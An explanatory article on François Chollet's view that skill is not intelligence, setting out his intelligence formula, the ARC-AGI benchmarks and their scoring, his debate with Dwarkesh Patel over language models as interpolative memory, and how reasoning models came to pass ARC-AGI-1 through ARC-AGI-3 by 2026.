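# François Chollet's argument that skill without fluid intelligence cannot transform the economy

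## How Chollet defines intelligence, and the test he built on the definition

François Chollet is an artificial intelligence researcher who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. He holds that skill at known tasks is not intelligence, and he describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a kind of memory that blends stored patterns. A stronger claim is that a system with plenty of skill but no fluid intelligence, the ability to handle a problem it has not prepared for, cannot transform the economy. This claim is partly a reconstruction of his position that connects two of his remarks. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that memorization can automate "almost anything" as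 long as the situations stay the same. In July 2026 he predicted a minimal effect on the labor market.

### Why a high score proves little

Chollet draws the distinction between skill and intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers had usually measured progress by picking a task that seems to demand intelligence from people, such as chess, and building a machine that does it well. Chollet objects that a developer can produce skill at any fixed task through priors or training data. Priors are whatever a system knows about a task before it starts to learn it. A programmer who understands chess, for example, can write that understanding into the code. With enough training examples packed closely enough together, even a lookup table that returns the answer to the most similar stored case can reach any score. The score then reflects the developer's cleverness or budget,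 and is little evidence of how the machine would do at something else.

Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, it played at the level of human champions. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played a reduced version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters. A human player at that level could learn the rest with far less practice than the system had needed.

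Chollet wants to measure generalization instead, which is the ability to handle situations that differ from past ones, and he sorts it into levels. Programs at the lowest level do not generalize because they face no uncertainty, such as a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game. Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. For example, an image classifier trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs can label a new photograph of a cat. Broad generalization covers a category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization is the ability to take on new tasks that share only abstract features with anything in the past, and the only examples are living things. In 2019 Chollet placed nearly all of machine learning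 at the local level.

The extreme level is the highest that Chollet asks for. He argues that human minds are specialized for the kinds of problems humans meet, so a test of general intelligence should take that range as its scope. He also insists that a situation should be new to the developer as well as to the machine. Otherwise a developer who anticipated the problem could build in the answer, and the machine would get the credit.

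### The formula

In words, a system's intelligence is the efficiency with which it turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks. Chollet writes it like this:

$$I^{\theta_T}_{IS,\,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T^{\theta_T}} \left[P_C \cdot \frac{GD^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}{P^{\theta_T}_{IS,T} + E^{\theta_T}_{IS,T,C}}\right]\right]$$

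The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $IS$ is the intelligent system, $T$ is a task, and $scope$ is the set of tasks over which the formula takes an average.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at task $T$.
- $\omega_T$ is a weight that puts skill at different tasks on a common scale. Somebody has to choose it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback the system practices on. $Cur_T^{\theta_T}$ is the set of curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, and $P_C$ is the probability of each one.
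- $GD$ is generalization difficulty: how much of the task's solution the practice material leaves out.
- $P$, with the system and the task as its subscripts, stands for priors, and $E$ for experience.

To put numbers on the last three, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity of an object, $H(s)$, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and $H(s|r)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it gets $r$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill at the task, and $R$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations. Let $IS_0$ be the system before training and $IS_t$ the system at step $t$, when it receives $data_t$. Then:

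$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, IS_0)}{H(S)} \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid IS_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \left[H(S \mid IS_t) - H(S \mid IS_t, data_t)\right]$$

Chollet describes generalization difficulty in words as the fraction of the solution that the training solution explains, but his equation gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. The equation's version is the one that makes sense, because a high value is supposed to mean a hard task.

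The experience term counts only information that is relevant to the task and that the system has not yet learned. If a system encounters useful information but fails to learn it, the formula counts that information again the next time it appears. Slow learners therefore accumulate a larger experience total, which counts against them.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both start with 100 of those bits built in, so $P$ is 0.1 for each. The practice material consists of 50 situations, and together with what is built in, the best short program for those situations still leaves 400 bits of the full solution open, so $GD$ is 0.4. System A goes through the 50 situations once, picking up 10 relevant bits each time, which makes 500 bits and an $E$ of 0.5. System B has to go through the same 50 situations 200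 times over. In each of those 10,000 rounds the material offers it 2 relevant bits, most of which it fails to keep, for a total of 20,000 bits and an $E$ of 20. Both end up with exactly the same skill. With one task, one curriculum each, and $\omega_T \cdot \theta_T$ set to 1, the scores are:

| | Skill reached | Rounds of practice | $GD / (P + E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | same | 50 | 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 |
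| System B | same | 10,000 | 0.4 / 20.1 ≈ 0.02 |

A is about 33 times as intelligent as B on this measure, and an ordinary benchmark would call it a tie.

A system can perform a task perfectly and still score zero for intelligence under Chollet's formula. This happens if the developer writes the whole solution into the system in advance, because nothing remains to generalize to and $GD$ is zero. It also happens if the practice material is so complete that the best program for it already solves the full task. The formula penalizes only the use of information. Chollet mentions that one might also want to limit computing time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out.

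Chollet's definition of intelligence leads fairly directly to a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a foundation, ARC Prize, around the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, adds that the system must do this on problems nobody designed or trained it for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third benchmark, defines AGI most fully, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

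ARC Prize rejects the popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, calling this a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. If AGI is defined separately from economic value, a system could in principle do most paid work without being AGI. Showing that a model lacks intelligence in Chollet's sense would then not show anything about its effect on jobs without a further premise about what the work requires.

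### ARC-AGI-1

The 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task is a small visual puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, each showing an input and its correct output, and must then produce the output for a new input. The grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colors. The solver builds the output from scratch, including choosing its size, and gets credit only if every cell is correct. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, whereas ARC Prize (2025) gives AI systems two.

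In one of the paper's puzzles, the input is roughly a black grid with an irregular red shape and, some distance away, a small blue square. In the output, the red shape has moved in a straight line until it touches the blue square, which has stayed in place. The next input-output pair has a different red shape and arrangement, and the red shape again ends up against the blue one. Nobody tells the solver that the colored cells form objects, that the objects can move, or that contact stops them. A person sees the rule almost at once. A program that had learned "shift the red cells down four rows" from the first pair would fail on the next.

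The puzzles require what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic concepts that people are born with or learn very early in childhood. Chollet took the idea from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues, and lists four kinds: objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and counting, and elementary geometry such as symmetry and containment. The puzzles contain no language. ARC Prize reasons that questions in English would disadvantage any machine that has not been trained on a vast amount of English text, and any human who does not speak English.

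The design can be read as an approximation of the formula. Everyone starts with roughly the same priors, the few demonstrations keep experience small, and the unfamiliar puzzles keep generalization difficulty high. With these three factors controlled, the percentage of puzzles solved can serve as a rough measure of intelligence. To keep the puzzles unfamiliar, Chollet published 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks and kept another 200 secret. ARC Prize later added a "semi-private" set of 100, which is hidden from the public but shown to companies' models during testing.

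But the percentage is still a skill score. It tracks intelligence only if the test-taker has not prepared by training on similar puzzles. Chollet told Patel that somebody could generate hundreds of millions of such puzzles, train on them, and score very highly because of overlap with the hidden set: "With enough scale, you can always cheat." In the 2019 paper, he also acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalization each puzzle requires or established that scores predict anything outside the test, and he suspected that the puzzles might not be varied enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, raises the related concern that a definition so closely tied to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Chollet's formula for intelligence can apply to any scope of tasks, so this objection weakens the benchmark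 more than the definition.

Chollet also thought a machine that solved these puzzles as well as people do would let anyone program a computer for a wide range of everyday tasks by showing it a few examples.

Chollet told Patel that average humans scored about 85% on the test, that any smart person should manage 90 to 95%, and that a five-year-old could get over half. The best data show lower averages. LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on all 800 public tasks, where earlier studies had used only some of them or variants. The average was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder evaluation tasks, though 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. The foundation's slogan, "Easy for humans", is true of a bright person at their best but a bit generous for the average person. People do solve the puzzles quickly; *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average time at about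 30 seconds.

### Two objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate the formula, because it relies on algorithmic complexity, which is uncomputable. Suppose a program could work out the complexity of any string of symbols. Then a second program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would produce a string that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

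Chollet accepts this and expects people to use a computable approximation. For instance, the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on the complexity of the original. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) takes a looser approach, treating algorithmic complexity as just one way to quantify the same basic ratio, the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that went into it. Either approach is good enough for a lopsided case like A and B, where any sensible measure gives the same ranking. They help much less with a real language model, because scoring one requires an estimate of how much of the solution to a new task was already in its training text, and people disagree about how much was. The formula is more useful for guiding the design of tests than for calculating scores.

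The other objection is that a user may not care where skill comes from. If a program drafts good contracts, a law firm has no reason to ask how many contracts it was trained on. Patel asked Chollet why it should matter that a model performs poorly on tasks outside its training if training can cover everything.

Chollet had already conceded much of this in his 2019 paper. He writes that task performance is the right measure when doing the task as specified is all anyone wants from the system. It falls short when the system has to deal with situations its creator did not plan for, adapt when the task changes, or move to a different task without human help.

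Other writers argue that a system can still be called intelligent after it has finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates the rate at which a system gains useful structure from the amount it already holds. On this account, a deployed system that no longer learns has a rate of zero but can still be highly intelligent because of the structure it holds. Chollet would call the frozen system a product of intelligence, as a road is a product of road-building. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, takes an intermediate position. It accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

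The time a system takes to relearn a changed task matters more to an employer than most of that argument, which is about a word. Suppose the invented systems A and B can each do 100 rounds of practice a day. When the task changes enough that they have to start over, A is back at full skill by lunchtime and B needs 100 days. B never catches up if the task changes every month, but if it changes once in ten years, the difference hardly matters and the employer should buy whichever system is cheaper.

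## Why Chollet calls language models interpolative memory

System B can at least start practicing again when a task changes. In June 2024, Chollet thought the language models of the time could not do that, because their developers trained them once and then froze them. He told Patel that such a model is a "big interpolative memory", a curve fitted to its training data that answers by blending stored patterns.

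### A curve through text

To interpolate is to estimate a value that lies between known ones. If someone measures the temperature on the hour throughout a June day and draws a smooth curve through the readings, the curve gives a good estimate for 10:30 that morning but is useless for estimating temperatures in December. Chollet thinks a language model works roughly this way, with a far more complicated curve and with text in place of temperatures.

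He sets out the mechanism in an essay, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). It starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google program that gave each word a vector, a list of numbers that work as coordinates. Training adjusted the coordinates until words that often occur together had a dot product near 1, meaning that their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and words that rarely do had one near 0. The researchers then noticed that they could do arithmetic with the results:

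$$V(king) - V(man) + V(woman) \approx V(queen)$$

Nobody had trained the program to do this. The step from "man" to "woman" had become a direction in the space, and adding it to almost any male noun gave a point close to its female counterpart.

Chollet thinks language models do the same thing on a far larger scale. A transformer, the type of neural network they use, repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors around it, giving more weight to those that are already close. This produces a space where a point halfway between two meanings has an intermediate meaning. Because a model has billions of adjustable numbers, it can also hold much more complex transformations than male-to-female, such as one that turns any poem into Shakespearean verse. Chollet calls these transformations vector programs and thinks a model contains millions of them.

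In this analogy, a prompt is a search query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite in the style of" point to a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. "Lyrically rephrase" would point to a neighboring program that behaves slightly differently. Because the store is continuous, users can get more out of it than training put in, though some of what they get will be false or meaningless. Chollet calls this "only a mental model", one of several useful ones, and he did not derive it from examining a model's internals.

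### Retrieving a program and writing one

Chollet told Patel that "reasoning" can mean two things. It can mean finding a suitable template in memory, putting in new values and running it. It can also mean building a new program out of pieces of old ones when no template fits, which is program synthesis. He thought language models did only the former, and his example was the Caesar cipher, a simple code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet:

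| Shift | CAT becomes |
|---|---|
| 3 | FDW |
| 5 | HFY |
| 9 | LJC |

If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, one rule covers every row. For a letter $p$ and a shift $n$, the coded letter is $(p + n) \bmod 26$, the remainder after dividing $p + n$ by 26. T is number 19, so a shift of 9 gives 28, which leaves 2, or C. The rule is no harder for 9 than for 3. Chollet said that models could do shifts of 3 and 5, which are common in examples online, but failed at 9. He concluded that they had memorized particular cases of the algorithm but had not learned the algorithm itself.

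Chollet made this remark in an interview, without data, and his conclusion is a bit hasty, because a model that had only partly learned the general rule would also do best on the shifts it had trained on most. The remark also doesn't describe current models well, since they can work through the alphabet letter by letter before answering, or write and run a short program that handles any shift.

In pure program synthesis, a computer tries combinations of basic operations until one reproduces the examples. This takes very little data. For example, if a code is known to be a Caesar cipher, the single example CAT → LJC is enough to determine the shift. But the search is difficult because the number of combinations grows rapidly with program length. Chollet said that people who took this approach to ARC typically used 100 to 200 basic operations. With 150, there are about 506 million four-step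 programs and about 256 quadrillion eight-step programs.

Deep learning has the opposite strengths to program search. Its training method, gradient descent, indicates at every step which way to adjust the curve, so it wastes little computing on blind guesses. But it needs examples packed densely over the whole range of situations. Chollet wants to combine the two by having a search build the program while a neural network suggests which step to try next. He compares this to proving a theorem, where a mathematician starts with a hunch about the shape of the proof and then works it through.

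### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that templates were all the models had. He cited GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which leading models scored about 95%. One question describes a class of 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and asks how many are some other age. The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought a model has to reason to solve this, while Chollet thought it needs only a stored template and the new numbers. Patel later mentioned that Scale AI had written new questions in the same style, and that the best models did just as well on them. This is good evidence that those models had not memorized the answers, but it does not rule out Chollet's explanation, because new questions in the same style call for the same templates.

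Google's Gemini 1.5 was a harder case for Chollet to explain. Its developers gave it a dictionary and a grammar book for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in its training data, and it could then translate into that language. Chollet said he would assume that the model had found the required template somewhere in its enormous training data. He had no evidence for this, and an unseen template could explain any success, so no success could count against his theory. His other reply was better because it could be proved wrong. The programs that solve ARC puzzles are very short, so a model that could really write new programs should solve the puzzles, and in June 2024 models mostly could not.

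Patel also raised grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, starts getting new ones right. It can happen with clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could store all 144 sums of a twelve-hour clock separately, but one short rule covers them all. Chollet explained grokking by the principle of minimum description length, which says that the shortest program that fits the data will generalize best. Pressure to compress leads the network to replace the stored sums with the rule. He called this "memorization plus regularization", where regularization is any pressure toward simpler solutions. When Patel asked whether that was just generalization, Chollet agreed that it leads to generalization.

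Chollet conceded that language models "have some degree of generalization" because they have a fixed number of parameters and must compress, so they store pieces of programs that they can reuse. Patel asked why models could not progress from rules for one skill to rules for many, and eventually to fluid intelligence. Chollet answered that the model is still a curve and a curve can only generalize locally. This is the weakest step in his argument. Networks had needed dense training data until then, but that does not prove that a large one cannot learn a general method of searching for solutions.

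Patel pointed out that people drill too. Children spend years on algebra before they reach calculus, and nobody says they have just memorized it. Chollet accepted most of this. He said that learning in school is mostly memorization, that a child who learns to add is storing a program, and that nobody can reason without a stock of such programs. But he insisted that people can do something else when their stored programs are not enough.

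By this point the two were arguing mostly about degree. Chollet granted that interpolation "can absolutely be creative". When Patel suggested that models already cover the earliest part of a spectrum that leads to general intelligence, he answered, "I think so." But he had also said that GPT-4 had more skill than its predecessors and generalized to the same degree. Both statements can be true if scaling up a model does not move it along the spectrum, but Patel believed it does.

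### Learning during the test

Test-time adaptation is any method by which a model changes its state or searches for a solution while it works on a problem. Chollet told Patel that language models lacked this. As evidence, he cited Jack Cole's model, which had only 240 million parameters and scored about 35% on ARC, among the best results at the time. Cole first trained it on millions of generated puzzles. Then, for each test puzzle, he trained a copy a little further on that puzzle before it answered. Without this last step, Chollet said, the score would be 1 or 2%.

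Another method doesn't change the model's parameters but has it write out a long chain of thought, trying ideas and discarding them. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his colleagues treat such a chain as a program in ordinary language. On one easy puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which searches for longer, used 138,000. The same report describes CompressARC, a network of just 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and learns only from the puzzle in front of it. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. That score is low, but all of it comes from adaptation, because the network has no stored patterns to retrieve.

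Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He also said that if a model scored 80% on ARC without having been trained to anticipate the test, language models would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

Patel's friends in the industry agreed that models needed some form of test-time search, but they expected it to be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet thought it was the hard part. He was right that models needed it, but too pessimistic about how soon someone would add it. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison collected, Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, guided by a language model, which is close to the hybrid he had described to Patel.

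He then narrowed his claim, writing in January 2025 that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and is no longer "pure memorized skill". The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, applies the memory description only to base models, which answer without test-time adaptation. It argues that reasoning models such as o3 work well where the base model has enough knowledge of the field and where answers can be checked exactly. Outside such fields, the paper argues, their ability falls off, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge".

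This contrast with people seems overstated. Hardly anyone can prove a theorem in a field they have not studied, and Chollet himself had told Patel that effective reasoning needs memory. How reasoning models get their answers is also disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled".

### Proofs of open problems

Open mathematical problems are a good test of Chollet's claim that language models are interpolative memory, because there is no finished solution to retrieve. In 2024 Patel, who was defending the models, said it made sense that they would not come up with new theorems as the smartest humans do.

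AI models now solve research problems in mathematics. In February 2026 the First Proof challenge posed ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in any training data. AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann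 Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Some writers doubt that such results are very novel. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts them into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. A counterexample needs only one object that breaks a rule, so a machine can keep guessing until it finds one. The unit distance result took more than guessing, but Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* describes it as a clever combination of existing ideas from several subfields, with no new technique.

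The point about counterexamples is weak. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and solve special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count only 78 counterexamples among them in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), credits the papers with "clever new ideas". Combining known techniques in new ways doesn't support the memory claim either, because Chollet defined program synthesis as building something new from existing pieces. A model that combines ideas from distant subfields into a new proof has done what he said in 2024 that language models could hardly do.

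His later claim about reasoning models holds up better. *ARC Prize 2025* is the closest he comes to a verdict on AI mathematics, and it dates from January 2026, before all of these proofs. In it, he and his colleagues treated the gold medal that AI systems had reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as reasoning that depends on knowledge. They expected AI to produce new scientific results in fields it had enough knowledge of, but regarded machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Mathematics has an enormous literature and, in Lean, an exact way to check answers, so on their account AI should succeed most there. Similar success in a field with little literature and no reliable checker would be stronger evidence against their account.

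By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require almost no knowledge. For a while, this contrast seemed to fit Chollet's description of language models as interpolative memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the gap to test software that did not retain the model's earlier reasoning. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

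The proofs are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by experience. A mathematician who proved the same theorem after reading a tiny fraction of what the model trained on would score far higher.

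## How AI systems came to pass the ARC tests, and how his AGI forecast moved

The ARC benchmarks test Chollet's claim that language models lack fluid intelligence more directly than open mathematical problems do. They control better for experience, because the test-taker has to work out each hidden puzzle from very little information. The claim held up well for base models, but models that reason before they answer have since passed all three tests.

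### o3 and ARC-AGI-1

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Much simpler programs did better. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, reached about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best contest entry reached 53.5% by training further during the test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Their developers had vastly increased the training data and computing power by then, so the poor results are good evidence for Chollet's account of base models.

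In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 computing limit. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet called o3's performance a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". His full account for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), tells readers to update all their intuitions about what AI can do.

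The larger o3 run passed the 80% score that Chollet had named to Patel, but it is debatable whether it met his condition that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Developers are allowed to do this, and the hidden puzzles were different, but o3 already had experience with the format, which a human tester would not.

Chollet said o3 had "non-zero fluid intelligence" but left open how much. People can solve the puzzles so quickly that the test can only distinguish a system with no fluid intelligence from one with a little, not one with a little from one with a lot.

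### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 to measure how much fluid intelligence AI systems have. It kept the colored grids but made each puzzle depend on several rules, applied together or in sequence. For example, a puzzle might use a small symbol to show which of two rules applies to each shape. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve all of them. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1.

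The new test, ARC-AGI-2, at first restored the old gap. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that base models scored 0% and o3 only 1 to 2%. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. By the following spring, the blogger ddxgz was calling the test "almost saturated" in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

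Contest entries, which have to run offline, took longer. The winning score in 2025 was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with stationary guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

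The games wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and they tried to keep the games different from one another. To check this, they wrote a single program that solved two games. If it was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, though the typical person does not finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

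The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because someone who tries every key in every position may eventually win without understanding anything. For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed it, and let $a$ be the number the AI took. The level score is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Squaring makes waste expensive, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The cap stops a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but its equation squares the cap, which gives 132%.)

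The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the AI completes the first $k$, is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term prevents great efficiency on early levels from making up for later levels that the AI never finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels:

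| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 |

The weighted total is 5.5 out of 15, or about 37%, although the AI completed four of the five levels. An AI that took five times as many actions as the baseline would get 4% for a level, and ARC Prize stops the run at about that point to save money. A very low score can therefore come from inefficient play as well as from complete failure.

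The score uses actions to measure the experience in Chollet's formula for intelligence, but this covers only experience of the game itself. It doesn't count anything a model learned before the game began or any thinking it does between moves.

### The dispute over memory

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. By then OpenAI had started to question the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and controls what it can remember.

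ARC Prize had kept this software minimal because it had seen how misleading a custom-built harness could be. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and could carry only its written reply from one move to the next. A harness from Duke University had raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The people who built the harness had supplied much of the intelligence needed for the first game, and that help did not carry over to the second.

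OpenAI objected to the minimal version because it deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarizes old material instead of discarding it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

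OpenAI had the better of this argument, since a human tester remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Chollet largely agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his reply, in which he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but could accept this as long as they report the settings and the cost.

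ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. One comes from its standard harness, which gives every model the same interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The other comes from the provider adapter, which uses the memory features provided by the model's developer. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the higher figure, 99.9%. Many reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still an eightfold increase in two months. With memory features, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol roughly 30%, according to an estimate that the forum commenter intenex quotes from the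 published scorecard.

Later models show the same gap between the two setups:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal. They better show which model is ahead, because the conditions are identical. The adapter scores are more relevant to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, and they satisfy the rule Chollet set out in July.

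### How Astra played

ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out testers who never completed the level, so Astra was beating the people who had succeeded. This contradicted the foundation's expectation that action efficiency would keep separating humans from AI, because even a model that could finish a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. The foundation now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

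Astra was efficient in some respects, but it cost much more per game than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

Astra took notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game. For example, "extend8 to3" meant a plan to lengthen the color-8 mechanism to 3. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze in tu93, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. Building a working model of an unfamiliar game and planning with it fits Chollet's description of program synthesis, the ability he had thought language models mostly lacked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models,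 also thought the system looked like a genuine advance, though he said nobody knew how robust the ability was.

ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a fixed goal, whereas real situations are often open-ended. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Withholding the label is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI, since 55 games are a narrow sample of human skills.

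### Training for the test

Companies may have raised their scores by preparing models for the benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how they could automate the kind of cheating that Chollet had described to Patel. A developer has a model generate and solve new puzzles, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

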